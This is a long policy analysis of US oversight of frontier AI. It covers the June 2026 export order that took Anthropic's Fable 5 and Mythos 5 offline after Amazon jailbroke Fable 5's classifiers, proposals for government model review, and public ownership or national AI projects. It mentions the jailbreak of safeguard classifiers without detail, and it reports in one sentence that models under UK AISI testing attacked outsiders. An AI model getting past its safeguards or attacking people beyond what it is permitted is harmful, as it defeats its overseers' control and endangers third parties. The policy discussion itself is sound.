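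The design of the safeguards explains some of the confusion. Fable 5's classifiers block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones that could serve either attack or defence. They also block many requests that are probably harmless, which gives what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that unlocks only requests within the margin makes the model answer what it normally refuses, but gives an attacker little. An official who sees a refusal fail has reason to worry, but can't tell how dangerous the jailbreak is without also comparing what the jailbroken model can do with what other tools already offer.

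In June the industry and the government had no agreed scale for that comparison. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could obtain it. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion.

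On June 26, after two weeks of talks, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and access returned the next day. Anthropic was still working with officials to extend Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. By July 25 at least one foreign government body, UK AISI, was running the model in its own tests.

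To get there, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It promised the government early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to give government testers a share of its computing power. The law firm Steptoe lists coordinating future launches with the government as one of the conditions.

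The early access is worth having, and it covers more than the executive order, which is limited to hacking. The extra protection is less evident. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that good, and other models could do what Amazon had shown, the shutdown probably prevented very little misuse. It also interrupted defensive work, because the organisations that had received Mythos 5 to find flaws in important software could not use it for two weeks.

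Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls. But in a LinkedIn post reported by CyberScoop, he wrote that the administration's AI policy showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He objected that the policy was unpredictable, whereas companies could at least have planned around the Biden administration's proposed rules, which he considered flawed and too complex.

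### Whether using a model is an export

Under US export law, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tell a single company, confidentially and in writing, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Lawyers call this an "is informed" requirement, and the June 12 letter imposed one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cites a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but restricts every foreign national.

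The legal dispute is over whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as exporting the model when the model runs on an American server. If the foreigner is in the United States, the relevant concept is a "deemed export", which means that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as exporting it to that person's country. The Commerce Department therefore has to show that answering a prompt releases the model.

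The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this interpretation is strained. Users exchange text with the model and never see its weights, architecture or source code. In 2016 BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

Commerce could reasonably reply that a model's answers can give away some of its abilities. Developers can train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, a method known as distillation, and Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. But export rules exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. The essay argues that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not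 make an answer from Fable 5 a controlled release.

Other legal grounds for the restrictions look no stronger. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and named no such items. Commerce could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled goods, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule with the entry that would have covered model weights. Although sanctions law already covers some cloud services, it bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which arguably include Fable 5's answers.

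One customer, an American company called Legion LegalTech with developers working from Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported that Legion argued no existing export classification covers access to models in the cloud. Legion dropped the case once access returned, before the court ruled. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of its lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

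The government can therefore still threaten to use the same power. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, was arguing that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). A company that receives another such letter will have to choose, as Anthropic did, between complying within hours and risking penalties based on an untested legal theory.

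Export law would not be a good tool against misuse even after a clear win in court, because it sorts users by nationality. The letter's terms would have let an American extortionist keep using Fable 5 but barred a Canadian hospital from it. The order stopped American criminals only because Anthropic couldn't tell its customers apart by nationality. Export controls have also historically worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods, according to *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026).

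### The review after the shutdown

After June, it was harder for a developer to treat the review as optional. The executive order still ruled out licensing, but every company had seen Commerce take a rival's best models offline for 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as if approval were a normal step. A developer can still refuse to take part, but it cannot know what will happen if it does.

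The White House finished its framework for the voluntary review in August and kept it private. Tucker (2026) described the new process on August 7 in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, when many of the details were confidential. The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, 2026) and on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

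Some of this secrecy is sensible. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train their models to score below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities worry the government most. Those reasons don't apply to the review procedure, since knowing how long a review lasts or what happens when officials find a problem is of little use to a hacker. While the procedure is secret, a small developer can't tell whether its next model will need a review, and the public can't check whether officials are following their own rules.

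On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly relays a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold the new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies", and said it had been the policy for every new frontier model.

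One argument for letting American testers go first is that each extra institution that knows a new model's weaknesses could leak them. But testing in sequence takes longer than testing in parallel, and the American and British governments have worked in parallel before, when both tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. British tests also provide a second opinion when officials in Washington have political reasons to be harsh or lenient with a particular company. The request did not end the cooperation, since OpenAI still gave the institute early access to GPT-6.2 Astra.

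A White House accord of September 29 did not clarify how the system works, since Conner's questions were still open two weeks later. The accord was voluntary, so it also could not require a developer to wait for the government's tests.

### Designs for a permanent review

The June episode strengthened the case for a more orderly review process. Proposals differ on who should test a model and whether anyone should be able to stop its release.

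In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes the smallest change. She objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides alone whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She would have federally funded research centres assess the models, while cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are nonprofits that work for the government under long-term contracts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

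The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, so they could probably start sooner than a new agency. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. But they depend on the government, and the ones Liu names already work for the Defense Department. The department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, so Anthropic might not regard the department's contractors as neutral.

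Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with its own legal power to act in an emergency, enough resources, protections against capture by industry, and a way for allied countries to recognise one another's reviews. With mutual recognition, an American agency could accept UK AISI's results, and the argument over who tests first would matter much less. He expects critics to say that companies or politicians would take control of the agency. He replies that the present system is already open to this, since in June the government acted on one company's unvalidated claims about another's product.

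That reply shows that the present system is bad, but not that an agency would be better. A captured agency could do more damage than an improvised letter, because its decisions would have clear legal force and it would be hard to abolish. Much would depend on details such as whether the president could fire the agency's head at will.

Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. Under the bill, that power might be narrow. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already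 before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, but the company said it would rewrite that wording.

| Design | Who tests | Who decides | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other agencies | NSA director, on whether a model is covered | None |
| June 12 order | Amazon first, then Anthropic and CAISI | Commerce Department | Export licence, on disputed legal grounds |
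| Liu | Federally funded research centres | Federal agencies | None added |
| Rasser | A new statutory agency | The agency | Emergency powers from Congress |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluators without a licence | A court | Only for an imminent catastrophic risk |

These proposals would have handled Amazon's report differently. Liu's assessors could have tried the same prompts on other models and told the government within days how much Fable 5 added beyond what those models could do, but her plan would not have stopped Commerce from sending its letter anyway. An agency like Rasser's could have made the same comparison and then chosen a smaller remedy, such as requiring a fix by a fixed date while the model stayed online. Under Anthropic's bill, the government would almost certainly have lost, which would have been the right outcome on the available evidence.

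A harder case is a developer about to publish the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon. No one can undo that release. Liu's plan and the executive order would both leave the developer free to go ahead. Under Anthropic's bill, officials would have to prove an imminent catastrophe before anyone had misused the model, which may be impossible. Only an agency with the power to act before release could reliably prevent it, so the argument for Rasser's approach is strongest for models whose release is irreversible.

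One weakness of all these designs is that officials would see a model only when it was nearly finished. The *Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* of November 2026 proposes resident examiners, like those in bank supervision, who work year-round at the firm they oversee. An examiner at an AI company could learn before launch how the safeguards worked, and could have explained Fable 5's safety margin in June. But examiners who work at a company for years may come to share its views, so the supervising body would need to rotate them.

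The tests matter little if the company cannot contest the decision, but an appeal that keeps a dangerous model online for months defeats the purpose of an emergency power. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, notes that lawmakers want such powers but have not made clear who would use them or when. American courts already have a workable compromise for other emergencies. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. A similar limit on the June 12 order would have required the government to defend its evidence by June 26, the day it first allowed some users back.

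### How an outsider can tell that a review is failing

People outside the government can see when models come out, what developers disclose about them and what officials do afterwards, but not classified benchmarks or developers' private test results.

An emergency order soon after a release is a bad sign if reviewers could have tested for the problem. The government had worked with Anthropic on testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet acted three days after launch on a report from Amazon. Any tester can miss a new jailbreak, so one case proves little. Repeated cases would mean that reviewers are missing too much or that the people who issue the orders are not listening to them.

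Unequal treatment is easier to spot. If several companies sell models with the same dangerous ability and the government acts against only one, it may be acting for some reason other than the risk. Anthropic warned that applying the June standard to every company would essentially halt all new frontier releases. Officials did not apply it that widely, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale.

The documents that developers publish with a new model are also useful when they specify which government body tested the model, how long it had access, and whether it had a version without safeguards. A statement that the company "worked with" the government could mean anything from weeks of testing to a single meeting. If a company skips the review without consequences, and others then skip it too, the review has become a formality.

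A review process also deserves suspicion if a year of releases passes without any late fixes, delays or restrictions on who can use a model. The process may be ineffective, or developers may now be fixing problems before they submit a model, which would be a success. A government could show which is true by publishing how many models it reviewed and how many problems it found, without describing the problems.

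For hacking, the most direct measure is the head start trusted partners get. An outsider can count the days between the partners receiving a model and the appearance of an open-weight model with similar skills, and can check how many important flaws the partners patched in that time. If the government's 30-day period gets longer while open-weight models catch up faster, the partners have less time to patch, and once they have none, the review delays defenders without delaying attackers.

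## Building or owning frontier models with public money

A government that builds or owns a frontier model can review it without waiting for a company to submit it. Officials choose what to train, who works on it and whether anyone outside the project can use it. The government also takes on the cost, and it, rather than a company, is responsible when something goes wrong.

Proposals range from a public laboratory that works alongside private companies, to joint projects with companies and allied governments, to a government takeover of the companies. Politicians have also suggested that the public own shares in AI companies, although a small shareholding may give the government no say over a model.

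### Why a public project might reduce misuse

The case for a public project rests on four claims. A single project gives thieves fewer places to attack than several companies do. A government doesn't depend on sales, so it can hold back a dangerous model for as long as necessary. Its researchers can see classified information about weapons and hostile groups. It can also stop other developers from releasing equally dangerous models, since one careless competitor could undo the project's precautions.

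The security argument for a single project is plausible but incomplete. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research nonprofit Forethought, points out that a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them and probably the best protection the state can offer. But some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a project bigger than all the companies it replaced could be easier to break into. It would also be a more valuable target, and foreign spies might attack it harder and sooner. Forethought expects that model weights would be harder to steal but the motive to steal them would be stronger, and does not claim to know which effect is larger.

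A foreign power with a large spy service can respond to better security by spending more on theft, whereas a criminal gang usually cannot. Forethought therefore thinks a single project is more likely to keep dangerous technology from spreading widely than to stop China from stealing it. But if the government can protect three or four companies equally well, it has no security reason to merge them.

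In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal argue that commercial pressure gives companies an incentive to release models without enough testing. They would rather have public employees, who answer to Congress and the press, be the first to handle an extremely dangerous model, and do so in a closed, classified facility. They add that the government has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples.

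That experience does not necessarily apply to AI. UK AISI, a government body, took up to three days in July 2026 to notice that models it was testing were attacking outsiders. Governments also have their own reasons to hurry. A project that politicians have justified as a way to beat China would be hard to pause when its models became dangerous.

A government might also restrict access to its model too tightly. Keeping a model inside a classified building stops criminals from jailbreaking it, but also stops hospitals and banks from using it to find flaws in their own software. Project Glasswing helped defenders because Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with dozens of organisations. Forethought expects a single project to share less than competing companies do, because it would face no competitive pressure to sell.

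Access to classified information is only a limited reason for public ownership, because governments can also give private developers useful guidance based on it. The National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a usable list of warning signs without taking over the company or revealing how to build a bomb. A public project could go further because staff with clearances could work from the classified material itself, which would help most with intelligence about current threats.

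A government gets the power to stop rival developers from law or from control over the supply of chips, and it can use that power without running a laboratory. Building a model does not give it that power, so a public laboratory alone only adds one more developer. Neither law nor a public laboratory stops a foreign company from publishing model weights.

Closing that gap would take a far more aggressive project. Barnett and Scher describe a US national project that aims to control AI development worldwide. It would have to bring in or outpace every other developer, keep its technology away from terrorists, and turn its lead into a decisive advantage over other countries without starting a war. They conclude that some of these tasks look so difficult that attempting the project could be unacceptably dangerous. A more modest national project would be safer, but foreign open-weight models would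 remain available.

### A partnership with allies and companies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a less confrontational version in which the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies would pool money and chips to train frontier models together. He models this on the F-35 fighter programme, in which one American company led the work, allied countries shared the cost, and those that paid more got earlier access and more of the technology. He notes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

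The partnership would grow in five stages:

1. The governments agree on funding, partners and a site, and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. They train one frontier model as a pilot, with risk assessments and tests throughout.
3. If the pilot works, they build a larger computing cluster and train a new model, and repeat this every year or two.
4. Remaining private and national projects join, because chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, or only to it.
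5. The partnership becomes a place where rival countries can check that nobody is training a dangerous model in secret.

Belfield ranked this design against a private project and a purely national one on seven properties.

| What he compared | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and safety | Allied partnership | National project | Private project |
| Avoiding races, conflict and misuse | Allied partnership | Private project | National project |
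| Security | National project | Allied partnership | Private project |
| Feasibility | Private project | National project | Allied partnership |

Belfield's ranking for misuse covers misuse by whoever runs the model, such as a government that turns it against democracy. He counts theft by outsiders under security, where the national project ranks first. The partnership's advantage on misuse is therefore mainly that it restrains the state. The rankings are his own judgments, which he offers as a contribution to a debate he does not expect to settle.

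He argues that the United States should include allies and companies because they would share the cost and control things the project needs, including the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines and the Taiwanese company TSMC's factories. He adds that the project's leaders would have to explain their plans to all the participants, which would make a reckless or secret decision less likely.

That last benefit may be modest. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and only consult its allies, who would have the right to leave. But he also wants the computing clusters to be in the United States, under American security, so an ally that withdrew would leave the computers behind. Its main leverage would be over the next generation of chips.

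The plan's effect on the risk of theft depends on how members use the finished model. They could connect to servers that the partnership runs, which would keep the weights in one place. Or the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access. Belfield compares this with a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. But inspectors can notice missing uranium, whereas copying weights leaves the original in place. Every licence holder would also add another site to secure, so the partnership would lose much of the benefit of having a single project.

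Strong protection would also change how researchers work. Belfield describes government sites where staff work in cramped, windowless rooms, leave their phones outside, and need approval to attend a conference abroad. Vetting can cover an employee's finances, family and drug use. He expects such rules to slow research and drive some people away. Companies are unlikely to adopt them on their own, and American law generally stops private employers from rejecting non-citizens unless the government requires them to. These obstacles are a good argument for government security rules, which could also apply to private laboratories.

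Competition to train the largest models would shrink from perhaps four projects to one, though companies could still compete to adapt and sell the partnership's models. Belfield's method for bringing in the remaining developers depends on frontier training continuing to need enormous numbers of scarce chips, and he says that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the case. There is already some reason for doubt, because open-weight models were only months behind the frontier in hacking ability in 2026, even with American limits on chip sales to China in force.

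### One Western project or several

Forethought examines what merging the Western projects would add if the government were already regulating and protecting them. Companies that fear losing to one another may cut their testing short. A merger would end that rivalry, but teams inside one project can race too, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them.

Rivalry can also improve safety. Companies publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, and they have a reason to look for faults in one another's models. In June 2026, Amazon employees got around Fable 5's safeguards. However useful their technique was to an attacker, fewer outsiders would have had the skill and motive to find it under a single national project. Forethought considers the effect of such a project on racing between the United States and China unclear.

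Some supporters of a single project argue that rising costs will leave room for only one developer anyway, so the government might as well design that project well. Forethought replies that two developers splitting the market evenly would both cover their costs if total market revenue were more than twice the cost of training a model. Higher costs will reduce the number of projects, but they will lead to a single one only if revenue doesn't keep up with costs. Competition law also works against a monopoly.

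Forethought's best guess is that merging projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one project. It is very unsure of this and calls its work a rough research note. It says it might be wrong if, for example, one project could have good enough security while several could not. This is the most important uncertainty in the debate for misuse. A government could investigate it before merging projects by trying to protect two or three companies to the standard it would want for a national project, then hiring skilled attackers to test them.

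Some designs fall between the two extremes. Forethought suggests a central project that only trains the basic model and tests its safety, then shares models slightly behind its best with several companies, which adapt and sell them. The most dangerous weights would stay in one place, and customers would still have a choice of supplier. But the companies' security would still matter, because they would hold weights that were recently at the frontier. Forethought's later *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which it describes as work in progress, explores a project run by several governments.

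### Public models alongside private ones

Sitaraman and Pascal propose what they call public AI, in which the government has its own data centres, models and technical staff while private companies continue to operate. The government would also regulate the large AI companies somewhat as it once regulated railways and telephone networks. For example, it might bar a cloud computing company from developing models, because the company could favour its own over its customers'.

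This design does little to prevent misuse directly. A criminal could still jailbreak a private model or download an open one, and Sitaraman and Pascal leave aside the debate over publishing weights. It helps indirectly, because officials who have trained a large model themselves are harder to mislead about whether a safeguard works or how long a fix should take. They could also run dangerous experiments without asking a company for access, which UK AISI could not always get in 2026.

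One of the proposed rules could even make misuse harder to prevent. Sitaraman and Pascal want model developers to serve all customers on equal terms, so that no company can choose which businesses survive. But preventing misuse often requires treating customers differently, as when a developer gives its strongest hacking model only to vetted defenders. The rule would need an exception for security, and the government would have to stop companies from using that exception to shut out competitors.

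Of the heavier forms of participation, public ownership does the least damage to competition and may increase it. A public laboratory gives the government an alternative when a contractor charges too much or withdraws a service. Public ownership is also the easiest of these forms to start small and to cancel. Sitaraman and Pascal complain that American efforts up to 2024 were too small and still depended on private suppliers. For instance, the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power, relied partly on contributions from the dominant AI companies.

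### What existing state projects are for

Governments already spend public money on AI models, mostly for reasons unrelated to misuse. President Trump launched the largest American effort, the Genesis Mission, by executive order in November 2025. The order directed the Department of Energy to link its supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train scientific models and AI agents that speed up research. It described the mission as comparable in urgency to the Manhattan Project, but its priorities were fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. It required cybersecurity measures and vetting for outside partners, which protect the platform but give the department no control over what private companies release.

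The earlier plan for the same department's laboratories, the FASST initiative, was closer to the concerns of this debate. Sitaraman and Pascal report that the department requested $455 million for it and that its aims included expertise in AI safety, alongside national security, science and energy.

South Korea's main aim is to avoid depending on foreign models. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by companies including Naver, SK Telecom and LG, to build national models with public support. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes the European Union's spending on large AI computing centres as part of a wider effort by states to avoid relying on private or foreign suppliers. Kalash sees the same motive in India, which funds computing power for its own developers, in the Gulf states, and in China, where AI infrastructure is an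 industrial and geopolitical project.

Some of these programmes add to the supply of open-weight models. Several of the Korean teams published the weights of their first models, and Switzerland's public universities did the same with Apertus in September 2025. In China, local government funds have invested in Zhipu, which has published the weights of several GLM models. Publishing weights makes sense for a country that wants its own businesses and researchers to benefit, and it adds little danger while the models are well behind the frontier. If one caught up, its public backers would have to choose between that aim and preventing misuse. A government that wants a public project to reduce misuse has to write that goal into the project's mandate, along with a rule on when the project may publish weights.

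### Public shares in AI companies

In the United States, debate about public ownership in 2026 has centred on money and democratic control. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on June 18 to put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund through a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares. Fortune (2026) reported that the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders wrote that the government would also have equal representation on each company's board.

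Those votes could in principle block the release of a dangerous model. But Sanders argues mainly about jobs, wealth and the power of a few executives, and does not mention criminals or terrorists. The commission would need technical staff and classified intelligence to judge whether a release is safe, and a company board would respond slowly to an emergency.

The fund could also create a new pressure to release models. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his office, a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in the country more than $1,000. If holding back a profitable model lowered the fund's value, every voter would have a small financial reason to object.

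Another provision of the bill would force large companies to separate their AI business from the rest, with a deadline of 90 days according to Thomson Reuters. An AI laboratory that relies on its parent company's data centres and security staff would have to replace them or arrange to rent them by then, and its model weights might be easier to steal during that time.

OpenAI has been open to a much smaller stake. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders in early June and told him that he supported public shareholdings but not a 50% stake, as Cappelletti and Kim reported in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership* (2026). That week President Trump spoke of "a partnership with the American public". By July 2, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5%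 stake* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the proposed donation at 1% to 5% and said the company had been discussing the idea with the White House for over a year. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

A 5% holding does not block any route to misuse, and it could make the government a worse regulator. Kalash warns that a state may hesitate to investigate a company or make it pay for harm when it owns part of that company. He would put the shares in a separate fund with few or no votes and bar the state from giving the company special treatment. These measures would reduce the conflict of interest but also remove any influence the state had over releases.

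Kalash's other suggestion is more useful against misuse. He proposes that if a company benefits from public computing power, energy or defence contracts, the state should ask for something in return, such as safety testing of its models. A contract can require this without public ownership.

A "golden share", which carries special rights such as a veto, would give the government more power for less money. The Trump administration has used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A golden share in an AI company could carry only the right to veto publishing weights or selling them abroad. The steel case shows that such a veto can work, but also that a government may use its powers for local politics, so the company's charter would have to define the right narrowly.

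### Control without ownership

In 2024 Cheng and Katzke set out the strongest argument that governments do not need to own AI companies. They reasoned that the United States would want control only over matters such as hacking, weapons and what China can obtain, and would care much less about how a company sells software to accountants. Buying the whole company to get those few powers would waste money and political effort.

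Cheng and Katzke identified 13 sets of tools that a government could use instead of full nationalization. Officials could monitor a laboratory's daily work, vet its staff, classify some of its research, restrict its customers, or limit its computing power. Each tool has milder and stronger versions, and a government could combine tools as threats grew. They predicted that such combinations would meet American security needs in nearly every situation, with full nationalization as a last resort, but they did not recommend any of these measures.

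In 2026, the government exercised some control over frontier models without owning any shares in their developers. The Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June, and the government obtained promises of early access to later models. But control without ownership needs a sound legal basis, and the department's disputed reading of export law did not provide one.

Full nationalization would give the government control over frontier AI development, but it would be expensive. Belfield considered it very unlikely because the government would have to pay trillions of dollars or else seize the companies and face years of lawsuits. He also thought that large nationalizations belonged to the past, which looks less certain now. The Trump administration took a 10% stake in Intel in 2025 and considered taking over Spirit Airlines in 2026, though it could not reach a deal. A severe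 AI-assisted attack could also change what Congress is willing to pay for.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that private owners cannot be trusted with AI, which he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. He objects that Anthropic's draft bill would have regulators step in only when a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. This objection is reasonable, but Congress could lower the threshold without taking ownership of AI companies.

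Ownership would give the government lasting control over hiring, security and releases at the companies it bought. It would not cover new companies founded by former employees, so the state would also have to ban or license private frontier development. Researchers who disliked the new rules might move abroad and take their knowledge with them. Ownership fits better in one of Cheng and Katzke's scenarios, where a small biotech company discovers how to use AI to design extremely lethal viruses, and the government buys the company and outlaws similar private research. The dangerous knowledge in that scenario is in one place and has few other uses, which is not true of a general-purpose model.

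### Innovation and capture

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, rejects every version of public ownership, including small stakes. He argues that competing companies discover what works by trying many ideas, while officials would have to pick which firms and technical approaches to support. He thinks companies would then focus on pleasing politicians. He also expects that slower progress would weaken the United States against its rivals, and that officials would use pressure to influence models' outputs.

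His main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares in the United States. President Carter chose the economist Alfred Kahn to run it, and Kahn decided that the board served the airlines so thoroughly that the best remedy was to abolish it. The example is a strong warning against letting officials decide who may compete, as they would under a single national project or Belfield's control of chip sales. It is less relevant to misuse rules, because another agency continued to regulate aircraft safety after Congress closed the board.

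Sitaraman and Pascal reply that a few companies already dominate chips, cloud computing and frontier models, so the choice is not between officials and thousands of competing entrepreneurs. Companies that face little competition tend to stifle new ideas. They also point out that public research programmes produced many important technologies. AT&T's Bell Labs, which admirers of big technology companies often cite, did its best-known work while the government regulated AT&T's prices and services.

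The reply works well for a public laboratory that competes with private ones, but it is much weaker as a defence of a single project, which would replace a handful of dominant companies with a single dominant developer. Thierer's own remedies, general taxes and regulations that apply to everyone, would preserve competition, but they would not give a government the secure facilities or technical staff it might need in an emergency.

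### The Manhattan Project comparison

Supporters of a national project often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The USCC recommended a similar programme for AGI in 2024, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear comparisons are leading AI policy astray.

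She finds one part of the comparison helpful. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. Many Americans are uneasy about leaving such decisions to one person. That concern supports outside checks on AI companies, but it applies equally to a national project that answers to one president.

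The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because most of the harm from an AI model comes from people who gain access to it and use it for their own ends, not from a leader's decision to use it. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release, and a government can keep them under guard without losing their value as a deterrent, but a model locked away in the same way cannot help the hospitals, software maintainers and researchers who need it.

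Belfield accepts part of this criticism. He prefers the F-35 to the Manhattan Project as a model, because the wartime project hid its budget from most of Congress and shut the British and Canadians out of its decisions after using their research. But he defends a narrower comparison with nuclear materials. Several steps in making advanced AI chips depend on only one to three companies, fewer than make any of the goods that countries control to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments could therefore monitor or limit large training projects by controlling chips. The comparison holds for training a frontier model, which takes a huge and visible data centre, but fails once someone has the weights, because running a finished model takes far less equipment and copying it costs almost nothing.

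Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project even though it had military guards, isolated sites and total priority for supplies. Belfield names Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, as perhaps the most important of them. Fuchs had to pass on what he knew in notes and conversations, and Soviet scientists still had to build the bomb, whereas a spy in an AI project could steal the finished model.

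## Whether a government can keep pace

Critics of participation doubt that any government has enough state capacity, meaning the practical ability to do what it sets out to do. They expect officials to be too few, too badly paid and too slow to supervise companies that release new models every few weeks. Readers can check much of this against budgets, hiring figures and release dates.

Whether a government can keep pace depends on the task, and it can do one well and another very badly. Testing work grows with the number of new models, since each needs its own evaluation. Security work grows with the number of developers and data centres, which changes much more slowly. Building a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so a government that wants to build one has to spend on the scale that companies do.

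### Hiring people

The US Tech Force shows how slowly the American government can hire technical staff even when it is trying hard. The Trump administration launched the programme in December 2025 to bring software, data and security specialists into government for two years. The administration wanted to hire 1,000 people, possibly by the end of March, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). By May it had hired 180 to 200, but only 10 had started work. "I'm learning the government hiring process does take time," said Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

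Executive Order 14409 then gave OPM 60 days to increase cyber hiring through the Tech Force. The programme still had only 10 people in post when Trump signed the order on June 2, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported that it had about 60 later that month and about 500 by mid-November.

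Between June and November the programme added almost 90 people a month. At that rate it would reach 1,000 in about May 2027, more than a year after the earliest target date. The slow start is the bigger problem for AI policy, because the programme had about 60 working staff after its first six months, and open-weight models take roughly six months to catch up with frontier models at hacking.

Low pay does not explain the delay, since Tech Force salaries run from $150,000 to $200,000. The US Digital Corps, an older programme for young technologists, starts people at $86,000. Personnel offices were not used to hiring from OPM's central list of candidates and were unsure which of the usual rules applied. The chief information officer of the Department of Energy complained that it took too long to get new hires started. Another official, Pete Waterman, wrote on LinkedIn that the legal preference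 for veterans had made hiring harder, and his agency temporarily put him on leave.

The Tech Force's 500 recruits are a good result by past standards. LawAI's *US Tech Force* notes that the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year. But the Tech Force followed cuts that pushed almost 20,000 technology workers out of the government, so it has replaced about one in forty of them. Its recruits are early in their careers and work across the government on problems such as health insurance fraud, and few of them are likely to test frontier models.

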